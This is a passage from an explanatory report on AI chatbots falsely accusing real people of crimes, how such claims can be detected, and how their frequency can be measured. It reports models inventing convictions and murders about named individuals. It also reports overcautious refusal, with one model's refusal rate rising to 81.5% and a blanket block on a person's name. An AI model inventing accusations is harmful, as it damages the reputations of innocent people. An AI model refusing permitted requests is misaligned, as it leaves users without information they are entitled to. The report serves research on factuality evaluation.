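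The invented sources are also weaker evidence of malice than a reporter's invented witness would be. Courts have treated a fabricated story as a sign that its publisher knew it was false, which makes sense when a reporter made it up. But language models also invent articles and books about harmless subjects, so a false citation under an accusation doesn't suggest that anyone at Google intended to harm Starbuck. The letters matter more because they could show that people at the company knew about the problem and did nothing about it.

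Starbuck's claim concerns the 22 statements made after the 2023 incidents with Bard, Google's earlier chatbot. The opinion treats those incidents as background to the question of what Google knew. Press reports sometimes describe the case too broadly. Claims Journal (2026) wrote that Google could be liable for Bard's answers, which allegedly linked Starbuck to the white supremacist Richard Spencer and argued for his execution.

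Robby Starbuck's case was still pending in mid-November 2026, according to 報新聞. It found no report of an appeal by Walters and no award of damages in any of the five disputes it reviewed. Starbuck's lawyers can now ask Google for its records. If those include the chats, they could show which questions already mentioned a crime and which were only about who Starbuck is.

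## Detecting the invented claims in an answer

Google's records may eventually show how its AI came to accuse Robby Starbuck, but that will be long after the answers appeared. A detector tries to catch a false claim while the model is writing it, or soon afterwards. For partial-truth errors it has to judge each atomic claim separately, because a single verdict on the whole answer would either throw out the true details or let the accusation through. Take this answer about the vet, in which her job and town are right and the conviction is false:

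> Odile Marrowby is a vet from Pellinsea. A court convicted her of stealing from an animal charity.

To find the false claim, a checker can ask the model again and compare its answers, read its internal states, or search the web for evidence.

### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

A model that is guessing often gives a different answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) measures this variation. The paper uses "confabulation" more narrowly than NIST does, for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. By this definition, a false conviction that appeared in every answer wouldn't be a confabulation.

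Their method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times (ten in the main experiments).
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "a court convicted her of theft" and "she was found guilty of stealing" form one group. Another language model makes this judgment.
3. Compute how widely the answers spread over the groups. In the simplest version, which needs no access to the model's probabilities, this is

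H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i.

Suppose that ten answers name ten different crimes. Each group has a share of 0.1, so the entropy H is ln 10, or about 2.30. If nine answers name murder and one names fraud, H is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.33. If all ten name murder, H is zero. Even if every answer is false, a detector that flags anything above 1 would flag only the first set, because in the other two the model repeats the same invented crime in most or all of its answers.

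The result also depends on how the checker words the question. If the checker asks only whether a court has ever convicted Marrowby, ten answers that name ten different crimes all mean yes, so they form one group and H falls from 2.30 to zero. Entropy also doesn't show which group contains the original claim. If nine answers said that Marrowby had no convictions and one called her a thief, H would again be 0.33, so the checker also needs to count how many answers agree with the claim.

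Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions and six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. On average, the method had a 0.790 probability of rating a randomly chosen correct answer as more reliable than a randomly chosen wrong one. The probability was 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which treats two wordings of one answer as different answers.

The researchers also tested the method on biographies. GPT-4 wrote about 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage, and the researchers checked 150 claims by hand and found 45 false ones. For each claim, they had a model write six questions that the claim might answer, collected three new answers to each question, and averaged the entropies. Regenerating whole sentences didn't work because one new sentence might describe the person's family and the next a job. The average entropy separated true claims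 from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

The procedure has two weaknesses when the claim is an accusation. First, the instructions ruled out yes-or-no questions, so a claim about a conviction could become "What was Marrowby convicted of?", which contains the accusation. The instructions also required the model to leave the claim's specific facts out of the question, which should prevent some of this. Second, GPT-4 wrote each new answer as the next sentence of the biography, with the earlier text still in its input. If that text already described her as a criminal, the new answers would tend to do so too.

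It also takes a lot of computation. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) points out this drawback of repeated sampling in general. At 18 new answers per claim, checking 150 claims requires 2,700 answers.

### Invented stories that stay the same

When the University of Oxford (2024) announced the method, Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." Later experiments suggest that such mistakes are common.

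Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, asked four models trivia questions three times each. One model answered all three times that Masahito Noto, a footballer, plays baseball. When a model got a question wrong every time, at least two of its three answers agreed in 59–77% of cases for three of the models and 16–30% for the fourth. A measure of disagreement scored 0.80–0.96 on the errors that varied and 0.34–0.55 on those that repeated. A score below 0.5 means the measure rated wrong answers as more reliable than right ones.

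The researchers acknowledge that this contrast is partly automatic, because they sorted the errors by agreement and then measured agreement. When they instead compared the wording and meaning of the full responses, the gap shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29, but it remained for every model and set of questions.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, used a stricter definition, counting an error as repeated only if all 16 answers had the same meaning. Semantic entropy scored 0.36–0.54 on these errors and 0.82–0.92 on the rest. In larger Qwen and Llama models, up to 72 billion parameters, varying errors were much rarer, while repeated errors were about as common or slightly more so. Repeated sampling may therefore miss a larger share of the mistakes that better models make.

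Claims that follow from an earlier false claim are also harder to catch. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compared the first false claim in a run with the false claims directly after it, in long answers from four Qwen3 models. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on the later claims, although there were nearly four times as many of them. In a crime story, new samples will probably agree on a prison sentence once the text contains a conviction. (Chakrabarti's title refers to errors accumulating within an answer. On one test the largest Qwen3 model still got twice as large a share of its claims right as the smallest.)

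Even so, repeated sampling works fairly well on biographies of lesser-known people. In *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026), counting how many sampled biographies supported a claim scored 0.83 on average across six models, ranging from 0.73 on GPT-4o to 0.90 on Qwen2. GPT-4o is the newest commercial chatbot in any of these sampling experiments, so they provide little direct evidence about the chatbots people use in late 2026.

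Repeated sampling might well have caught the murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, since chatbots also described him as a politician and a company CEO. It would probably have worked less well for Brian Hood, because a model that strongly associates him with a bribery scandal could call him guilty every time. When a chatbot retrieves the same web page before each answer, the answers may agree only because it misreads the page the same way each time.

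### Asking about one claim in a new chat

Fan and colleagues noticed that sampled biographies can agree with each other even when the model is unsure of the facts. In one example, a model gave a historical figure the wrong profession and then invented a career to match. Other samples were much the same. But when the researchers opened a separate session and asked only about the profession, the answers varied.

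Their method uses this difference. It splits an answer into claims, writes up to three questions about each, and asks them without the rest of the biography in the input. It then estimates what percentage of the new answers contradict the original text. A claim also inherits some of the doubt about the claims before it:

W(i) = Σⱼ dⱼ e^(−λ(i−j))

Here dⱼ is the share of contradictory answers for claim j, the sum runs over all claims up to claim i, and λ sets how fast the influence of earlier claims fades. Suppose 80% of new answers contradict the conviction, 10% contradict a prison sentence mentioned directly after it, and none contradict her job or town. If influence halves with each claim, the prison sentence gets a weight of 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.50 instead of 0.10. The full method combines this weight with the count of agreeing biographies, and Fan and colleagues report that it outperformed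 the existing methods they tested it against.

For accusations, the separate question has to be neutral. "Which charity did Odile Marrowby steal from?" would encourage the model to invent a charity, and if it kept inventing the same one, the claim would pass the check. "Has Odile Marrowby ever been convicted of a crime?" at least lets the model answer no.

### Probes on internal states

A probe doesn't require extra answers because it reads the model's internal states as the model writes. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score every token of an answer. The entity recognition features in Gemma 2, by contrast, respond to whether a name is familiar.

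The researchers first needed long answers with every invented detail marked. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B each answered about 8,000 prompts on subjects such as medicine, court cases and the lives of notable people. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out names, dates, places, quantities and citations, searched the web for each, and labelled it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted details with either of the last two labels as invented.

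The simplest probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of numbers inside the model at a late layer, w and b are values learned from the labelled answers, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. Each name or date gets the highest score of any of its tokens, because in "born in 2002" perhaps only the last two digits are wrong. A stronger version also trains small additions to the model itself, called adapters.

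| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Probe, model unchanged | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Three other models gave similar results. Asking the two Llama models whether a sentence they had written was false worked much worse, with scores of 0.58–0.68.

The comparison is a little unfair to semantic entropy. Obeso and colleagues computed it by regenerating the text from just before each name or date, so earlier mistakes carried over into every sample. Fan and colleagues designed their separate questions to avoid this problem. On short trivia questions, where there is no earlier text, semantic entropy scored 0.91 on the smaller model and 0.81 on the larger one. The probe with adapters still did better, at 0.97 and 0.98.

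Despite its score of 0.90, the probe would still make many errors in use. With the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 10% of the true details, it found about 70% of the invented ones. In a biography with 17 true details and three invented ones, it would flag about two true details and two invented ones.

In another experiment, Obeso and colleagues made Llama 3.3 70B stop and abstain whenever a token's score passed 0.5. On SimpleQA, wrong answers fell from about 55% of all questions to 9%, but correct answers also fell, from 21% to 10%. That might be a good trade for questions about private people, but the researchers consider it impractical for general use.

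### False links between real people and real events

The probes look for invented names, dates and similar details, but a false accusation may contain none. The false claim "Brian Hood pleaded guilty to bribery at Note Printing Australia" names a real man, a real company and a real scandal. Obeso and colleagues describe errors of this kind, where real things are falsely connected, as the core limitation of their approach.

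The probes may still catch some false relations. Claude was told to judge whether a detail was right in its sentence, not just whether it existed, and it sometimes marked a whole phrase when it couldn't place the error in one name. For example, it marked a phrase attributing the Senate's failure to ratify a treaty to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson, a real politician. But such phrases were a minority of the training examples. The researchers report similar scores for people, dates and organisations, but no separate score for false relations.

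Such a score would probably be low, because Cheang and colleagues found that probes were much worse at catching errors built on a real association, like Barack Obama's with Chicago, than at catching guesses. Training the probes on both types also made them worse at catching guesses, and their scores fell from about 0.9 to 0.8. The researchers conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something, not whether the result is true.

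Tan and colleagues' probes detected repeated errors better than semantic entropy did, scoring 0.69–0.86. Adding a probe on a second model, which read the first model's answer, raised the scores to 0.79–0.93. This helped because different models seldom repeat the same mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated one. A second model would help less with an accusation like the one against Hood if it had learned the same misleading association from the same news coverage.

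*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports much higher scores for probes, from 0.904 to 1.000 on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and at most 0.541 for methods based on sampling. Both results are hard to reconcile with the other experiments. A perfect score suggests the probe may have learned how a particular dataset words its false statements, and sampling did far better in Farquhar's tests.

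Probes also transfer unevenly from one task to another. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) finds that the internal patterns related to truth point in almost unrelated directions for different tasks, which could explain the difference. In Obeso and colleagues' experiments, probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. The biographies in those experiments covered notable people, so a probe for invented crimes about strangers would need separate testing.

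Outsiders can't attach a probe to ChatGPT, but they can run its answer through an open model and probe that model instead. Obeso and colleagues found that probe scores fell by only about 0.02–0.04 when the text came from another model. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses the same method to check whether answers, including some from two closed models, agree with the documents supplied to the model. Its scores were lowest on summaries, at 0.770–0.838, and Google's AI Overviews are summaries. Even a perfect probe of this kind would not flag a conviction that appears in the documents but belongs to somebody else.

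### Checking claims against search results

Sampling and probes both depend on what happens inside a model, so neither can show that a confident claim is false. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) argues that measuring uncertainty can't solve persistent errors and that fact-checking against outside knowledge may be necessary. Cheang and colleagues also recommend such fact-checking.

Tools such as FActScore and SAFE split an answer into atomic claims, retrieve evidence for each one, and check whether the evidence supports it. This is slow because one sentence can produce dozens of claims that each need several searches. Obeso and colleagues tested their simpler labelling system by rewriting 100 Wikipedia passages as dialogue, planting 904 errors, and having Claude 4 Sonnet check the results. It caught 729 of the errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. In a separate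 check of 50 labels on ordinary model answers, a person agreed with 84%.

Claude gave the right verdict on every planted error it examined, but it never picked out the other 175 for checking. An accusation with no name, date or number might be easy to miss in the same way, so a checker for biographies should be explicitly instructed to extract every claim about crime or misconduct.

Wikipedia is also about the easiest material to verify. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that such checks depend heavily on how much their sources cover, and no source covers most private people. A newer model would probably search better than Claude 4 Sonnet, but better search doesn't help when no page about the person exists.

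### When the search finds nothing

Searching for a claim about a private person usually turns up nothing, whether the claim is true or false. For example, a search may find no page about either Marrowby's two real daughters or her invented theft.

The two silences don't mean the same thing. Suppose that a page about somebody's children exists for 3% of private people, and that 60% of convictions for stealing from a charity leave a report that a search can find. Finding no page about the daughters then reveals almost nothing, because there would be none in 97% of cases even if the claim were true. Finding no report of the conviction is more informative. If the checker started with a 1% chance that she was guilty, the chance falls to about 0.4%:

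(0.01 × 0.4) / (0.01 × 0.4 + 0.99) ≈ 0.004.

Finding no news coverage is even stronger evidence against a claim when the crime would have been famous. ChatGPT's story about Holmen included wide media coverage and a shocked nation. If the story were true, newspapers would have published many reports about it, so noyb's failure to find any in its archive search nearly disproved it.

An accusation without a source should therefore count as unsupported, even if the checker hasn't proved it false. If the checker instead accepted every claim that nothing contradicted, it would pass nearly every invented crime, because hardly anyone writes that a person has a clean record. Leaving out a true conviction also usually does little harm, whereas including a false one can make someone lose a concert or their reputation.

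Obeso and colleagues treat claims labeled "Insufficient Information" as invented, a rule that would remove unsupported accusations. Applied to every claim about a private person, it would also remove the mention of the daughters, and often the job and the town. A sensible checker would require a source for accusations and be more lenient about harmless details. It should also record "unsupported" separately from "false", since some unsupported claims are true.

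A cited source supports an accusation only if it makes that accusation about the right person. When Bing accused Jonathan Turley, it cited a column in which he denied the story. An answer that merges people with the same name can also pass a claim-by-claim check, because each claim is true of one of them.

### The three detectors on one answer

Suppose Marrowby had reported the charity theft to the police, and the model recalled her name and the crime but gave her the wrong role. The made-up results below assume that the model answered a question about each claim ten more times and that her veterinary practice has a web page.

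| Detector | "A vet" (true) | "From Pellinsea" (true) | "Convicted of stealing" (false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Ten answers agree: 0 | Seven agree, three name other towns: 0.94 | Nine agree, one names fraud: 0.33 |
| Probe | Probably passes | May flag a rarely mentioned town | May pass, because the link to the theft is real |
| Web search | The practice's page supports it | The practice's page supports it | Unsupported, if the checker reads her role correctly |

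Semantic entropy ranks the true town as the least reliable of the three claims. If a developer deleted every claim that scored above 0.5, the answer would lose Pellinsea and keep the conviction. The search does better, but a careless checker that found her name in a report of the theft could make the same mistake as the model.

If the model had instead made up the crime from a news template, all three detectors could flag the conviction. Its new answers would probably name different offences or none, the probe would be more likely to detect a guess, and the search would find no report.

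If another Odile Marrowby committed the crime, the search would find a real report and might wrongly confirm the claim about the vet. Repeated sampling could help here if the developer first switched off the chatbot's web access. A model with nothing stored about either woman should then decline to answer or give varying answers, which would show that the conviction came entirely from the retrieved page. A person could also compare the age, job and photograph on that page with what is known about the vet.

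Sampling and probes are likely to miss many of the same errors, because both can fail when the model consistently makes the same false association. Search fails for different reasons, such as a missing page or two people with the same name. A developer who can afford only two of the three should pair search with one of the others. They should use the cheaper method to choose which claims to check, never to approve an accusation as accurate.

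## Measuring how often a model makes false accusations

A detector checks one answer at a time, but a developer deciding whether to release a new model needs to know how often it falsely accuses people across thousands of answers. The usual accuracy measures don't show this, because they count an invented conviction and a wrong graduation year as one error each.

### Factual precision

Factual precision is the share of the atomic claims in an answer that are true. The standard way to measure it comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, who asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. For each biography,

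factual precision = (claims that Wikipedia supports) / (all claims in the biography).

A system's FActScore is the average over all the biographies it writes. People about whom it abstains don't count.

Freelancers checked the biographies by hand for about $4 each. ChatGPT scored 58.3% and declined to write about 14.2% of the people. Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the people who appear most often in training text to 16% for the rarest, and all three systems made more errors late in a biography than early on. Today's models do much better, but a model's score on well-known people is still a poor guide to its accuracy on private ones.

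The answer about Arve Hjalmar Holmen that noyb published makes about thirteen claims. Four are true if the checker accepts Trondheim as the family's home. The boys' ages are unverified, so they count as unsupported. The score is 4/13, or 31%, because most of the answer is about the invented crime.

Now suppose a chatbot writes a longer biography of Odile Marrowby that contains 40 claims. Of these, 39 are true and one is the false claim that a court convicted her of theft. The score is 39/40, or 97.5%. A 40-claim biography that got only her graduation year wrong would get the same score.

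The formula gives every claim equal weight. Min and colleagues list this among their assumptions, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, keeps it. Equal weights are reasonable for estimating how much of a text a reader can rely on, but they have odd effects on how accusations are scored. If the 40 claims included the year of the theft, the sum, the victim and the prison term, five would be false and the score would drop to 87.5%. A bare statement that Marrowby is a convicted thief therefore lowers the score less than a detailed one, although it could lose her just as many clients. A model can also raise its score by adding true claims, and with 99 of them around the same false conviction it would score 99%.

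### Counting serious errors separately

Suppose that two models each write 1,000 biographies of 40 claims.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dates and other small errors | 1,000 | 500 |
| Invented convictions | 0 | 10 |
| Factual precision | 97.5% | 98.7% |

A developer who looked only at factual precision would choose Model B, which falsely accuses one person in a hundred.

One possible remedy is to weight the claims by severity:

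weighted precision = (total weight of the true claims) / (total weight of all claims).

If a conviction has a weight of 100 and everything else has a weight of 1, Marrowby's biography scores 39/139, or 28%. With a weight of 10 it scores 39/49, or 80%. The choice of weight is fairly arbitrary, and a reader who sees only the 80% can't tell whether the model invented one conviction or got ten dates wrong. The weights also give a model extra credit for mentioning true convictions, so it might mention them when nobody needs to know about them.

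A simpler option is to report a second number, the share of answers that contain a serious false claim about an identifiable person. This share is zero for Model A and 1% for Model B. The evaluator has to define "serious" in advance, for example as any claim of a crime, sexual misconduct or professional fraud. They should also record which true details appear beside each accusation, since a correct town and job help a reader work out which Odile Marrowby the answer is about.

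OpenAI has published a count of roughly this kind. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report that accompanied the model, a grading model with web access checked answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations and sorted the errors into major and minor ones. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in that report, gives the results:

| Model | Claims that are incorrect | Answers with at least one major error |
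|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |

Whether GPT-4o or o3 ranks higher depends on the column. The differences between them are small enough to be noise, but they show that the two measures needn't agree. Major errors include mistakes on any subject, so the table doesn't show how many answers contained an accusation. The grading was also imperfect, since people who checked the same claims agreed with the grader only 75% of the time. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

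The same report uses biographies from FActScore. The grader, o3, lists the claims in each answer and checks them on the web in batches of ten. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, the error rate is 3.7% of claims for gpt-5-thinking and 24.2% for o3. In *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, the rates are 1.0% and 5.7%. Even at 1.0%, a 40-claim biography contains 0.4 errors on average. The charts don't separate wrong dates from invented crimes.

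### How marking affects guessing

Marking also affects how models behave, because developers train them to do well on tests. Under the usual right-or-wrong marking, a guess with a chance p of being right earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing never lowers a model's score. OpenAI's researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

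They propose that a test should state a confidence target, t, in its instructions. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For a target of 0.9, the penalty is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points.

| Chance of being right | Average score, right-or-wrong marking | Average score, t = 0.9 |
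|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −7 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −4 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.5 |

The rule reverses the order of two models in OpenAI's published SimpleQA results. Ordinary marking puts o4-mini slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini, with 24% of answers right against 22%. With a 9-point penalty for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score 24 − 9 × 75 = −651 points per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score 22 − 9 × 26 = −212. A model that abstained on every question would beat both with zero. The comparison is a little unfair because the models weren't told about a penalty, and they might have abstained more if the instructions had stated the target.

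Stating the target also lets an evaluator check whether a model acts on its own uncertainty. The evaluator can ask the same questions with targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 and see whether the model answers fewer questions, and gets a smaller share of its answers wrong, as the target rises.

A target of 0.9 is still far too low for accusations. A model that accused people whenever it was 91% sure, and was right 91% of the time, would be wrong about nine in every hundred people it accused. The penalty for a target of 0.999 is 999 points. OpenAI's researchers accept that the ideal penalty would reflect likely harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They also acknowledge that their scheme treats all errors as equally bad.

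Biographies are also harder to score because they make many claims. The paper suggests treating an answer with any falsehood in it as an error, which would favour short, careful answers. If a model is 99% sure of each of 40 independent claims, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%. With a target of 0.9, the model should not write that biography, but it could write one with ten such claims, which would have a 90.4% chance of being entirely true.

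Marking each claim separately would be more forgiving, perhaps too forgiving. Marrowby's biography would earn 39 points for the true claims and lose 9 for the conviction, for a total of 30. A cautious biography with ten true claims and no accusation would earn only 10. True details about a person can offset an accusation against them, so this kind of marking still needs a separate count of accusations.

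### Existing tests with questions about people

OpenAI's PersonQA is the best-known benchmark devoted to people. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes OpenAI's description of it as "a dataset of questions and publicly available facts". It measures how often a model answers correctly and how often it hallucinates. Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* gives the hallucination rates OpenAI published in April 2025: 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's poor result to its size, since smaller models store fewer facts.

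Those figures are now old. The GPT-5 report, published four months later, gives results for SimpleQA and FActScore in its section on hallucinations but none for PersonQA. The equivalent section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no benchmark of questions about people either. PersonQA was also a poor measure of false accusations. It relies on public facts, so it can't cover people about whom little is public, and its hallucination rate doesn't distinguish a wrong birthplace from an invented crime.

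OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on real conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It measured how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. The second measure could be useful for people in Holmen's position, because it would show whether a new model repeats an accusation someone has already reported. But OpenAI first removes identifying information from the conversations. This presumably includes the names of private people, and a question about Holmen can't test whether the model repeats the accusation if his name is missing. OpenAI also warns that these conversations are unusually difficult cases, so the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

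In *MonperrusBench* (2026), the software researcher Martin Monperrus asked roughly thirty models for a biography of himself. He has no known namesakes and can check any statement about his own life. Thirteen models made no errors, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, while Grok 4 made nine. He lists invented awards, degrees, jobs and software, but no invented crimes.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. Monperrus asked each model only once, and even if 2% of answers contained an accusation, there would be a 55% chance of seeing none in thirty. He has published research and supervised students, so training data contains more about him than about a vet. One Qwen model answered that it knew of no widely recognised figure by that name. Monperrus counts this as a different kind of failure, but for most private people it would be the best available answer.

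*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes the closest thing to a test for partial-truth errors. Before releasing this version of Apertus, an open language model from Switzerland, the developers looked for biographies that contained enough correct information to identify a private person but were otherwise wrong. They also used a two-stage prompt to see whether the model would accept a nonexistent lawsuit as real. They did this in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian.

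The model refused to write most of the biographies. The others came with disclaimers or didn't match any real person closely enough to identify them. The model rejected the non-existent lawsuit almost every time in four of the languages, but not in Serbian, which the developers had included as a language with relatively little training text. A test in English alone would have missed this. The developers don't say how many people, answers or accusations there were, so nobody can calculate a rate to compare with another model's.

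*Apertus* (2025) reports a different weakness in an earlier version, which consistently declined to provide information about private people but did so less reliably when their names resembled those of public figures. This fits the idea that a familiar-looking name can lead a model to answer when it would otherwise decline.

Other benchmarks use the word "defamation" for something other than a model's own false accusations. The scenarios in *SafePyramid* (2026) involve users who want help with risky text, such as an exposé of a local business owner based on anonymous tips. A model could handle all of these well and still falsely call a stranger a murderer when asked "Who is this?" *HalluScore* (2026) does count partly false answers separately, but its questions are in Arabic and were chosen because models tend to get them wrong.

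### A test for partial-truth errors

A better test would combine four groups of people, because no single group can show both what a model invents and what it gets right.

| Group | What the evaluator knows | What the group measures |
|---|---|---|
| Invented people | Nothing about them can come from recall | Crimes and lucky details that a name alone produces |
| Invented people with planted web pages | Exactly what each page contains | Wrong roles and merged identities |
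| Consenting private people | Facts that they supplied beforehand | Partial-truth errors about real names |
| Public figures with real convictions | Court records | Whether the model still reports true convictions |

Testing a model on invented people is easy and harms no one, provided that the evaluator first checks that no real person has the name. *PhantomBench* (2026) similarly tests models on invented terms and entities, and found that hallucination rates depended heavily on the question. Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated in 13.8% of cases when asked what something meant and 1.4% when asked about a date. For Mistral 7B the figures were 50.5% and 23.7%. A test of accusations should therefore use several wordings, including the open "Who is Odile Marrowby?" and a request for a full biography.

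Researchers would put the planted pages in a closed search system that only the test can reach. One page could report a theft under an invented journalist's byline, and another could describe a thief who shares a vet's name. Researchers who train their own models could also put the same texts in the training data, much as Zucchet and colleagues did with their fictional biographies, and compare recall errors with retrieval errors.

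Testing only invented people isn't enough, because models can often tell invented names from real ones and may decline to answer more often about the invented ones. The test therefore also needs the consenting volunteers. They should include court reporters, lawyers, police officers, witnesses and people who share a name with an offender, who are at particular risk of being given the wrong role or confused with someone else. Before seeing any answers, each volunteer would fill in a list of facts, including home town, job, number of children and any convictions, so that nobody can decide afterwards which details count as a striking match.

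Public figures with well-documented convictions serve as controls. Without them, a model that refused to discuss crime at all would get a perfect score, even though users sometimes have good reasons to ask about a politician's fraud conviction. The controls also prevent a model from passing leading questions such as "What did X go to prison for?" by always denying that X went to prison.

The evaluator would ask the questions about each person in both neutral and leading forms, each with search on and off. The evaluator should report results for leading questions separately because even good models sometimes accept a false premise. hugobowne's *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises an Anthropic test in which Claude Mythos Preview rejected false premises 80.0% of the time and the smaller Haiku 4.5 rejected them 56.7% of the time. Those figures are for false premises in general, and false premises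 about crimes could be easier or harder to reject.

The evaluator can estimate how many correct details are lucky guesses by marking each volunteer's answers against another volunteer's list of facts. Suppose the answers name the volunteer's own home town 12% of the time, and the home town of another volunteer from the same country 4% of the time. Guessing would then account for about 4 percentage points, and recall or retrieval would probably account for the other 8. The two volunteers should be of similar age and background, since names can hint at both.

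The same baseline applies to partial-truth errors. If 1% of answers contain an accusation and a guessed town is right 4% of the time, 10,000 answers will include about four accusations with the right town by chance. Finding forty such accusations would suggest that the model had information about the people it accused.

### How many answers are enough?

Accusations are rare, so a small test will usually find none. If each answer has an independent chance p of containing one, the chance of seeing none in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 3,000 answers and a rate of 0.1%, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. An evaluator who finds no accusations in 3,000 answers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. More generally, if n answers contain no accusations, the 95% upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n.

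At a rate of 0.1%, a million questions about people would produce about 1,000 false accusations. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the evaluator would need three million answers with no false accusations.

The answers also have to be independent, and repeated answers about the same person are not. Suppose the evaluator asks about 200 volunteers fifteen times each, for a total of 3,000 answers. One model might accuse anybody 0.1% of the time because it occasionally starts to write a crime report. Another might accuse one person in a thousand every time, as a model could do with someone like Brian Hood, and never accuse anyone else. Both models have the same average rate, but there is an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) that the second accuses none of the 200 volunteers, and asking about them more times wouldn't help. With a fixed budget, it is usually better to ask about more people and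 repeat each question less often.

Each question should start a new chat, with the sampling settings that ordinary users get. Some evaluators set the temperature to zero, as Monperrus did where he could, so that the model almost always picks its most probable token. This makes results easier to reproduce but hides less probable answers, which may include accusations.

Comparing two models takes even more answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a rate of 0.1% and one of 0.05% at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator would need about 47,000 answers from each model.

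A more efficient method is to estimate the rate in stages. Suppose 100 out of 5,000 answers reach a point where they have mentioned a crime or tragedy but haven't yet accused anyone. The evaluator can cut each of these answers off at that point and have the model continue it 20 times. If 5% of the 2,000 continuations accuse the person, the overall rate is about 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%. Reading the original 5,000 answers would turn up only about five accusations. The method requires the model to continue a partly written answer, which many commercial chatbots don't allow, and it misses accusations that appear without an earlier mention of a crime or tragedy.

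Grading errors matter more when false accusations are rare. If 0.1% of answers contain a false accusation and a grading model wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, 10,000 answers will contain about 10 false accusations and produce about 100 false alarms. A person therefore has to read every flagged answer, and a sample of the rest to find what the grader missed.

Developers would also have to publish the size of the test. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the hallucination rate OpenAI gave for GPT-6 Astra went from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day of the launch. OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version and set-up. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card didn't include the number of test items for this benchmark. That number matters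 when measuring accusations because finding none in 50 answers would still be consistent with a rate of almost 6%.

### Refusals and the privacy of the people tested

A model can avoid making false accusations by refusing to discuss anyone, but that would be as unhelpful as the block on Martin Bernklau's name. An evaluation should therefore report both how often the model falsely accuses people and how often it gives well-documented facts when asked.

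The Apertus results show why both numbers matter. Its developers measured refusals on the hard part of OR-Bench, a set of prompts for finding unnecessary refusals. The smaller model refused 3.6% of them after the first stage of post-training and 81.5% in its final form. The larger model's refusals rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Some of the prompts do deserve a refusal, so the developers consider only the trend meaningful. But a model that refuses this much more often may decline to write about private people because it refuses more in general, without having become any better at separating true claims from false ones.

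The rate of false accusations also depends on whether it is calculated per answer or per question. If a model answers 100 out of 1,000 questions about private people and makes one false accusation, the rate is 1% of answers but 0.1% of questions. The rate per answer helps a reader judge how much to trust an answer, while the rate per question helps the public estimate how many accusations to expect. FActScore uses only the answers, so a model that abstained about everyone except celebrities could score very well.

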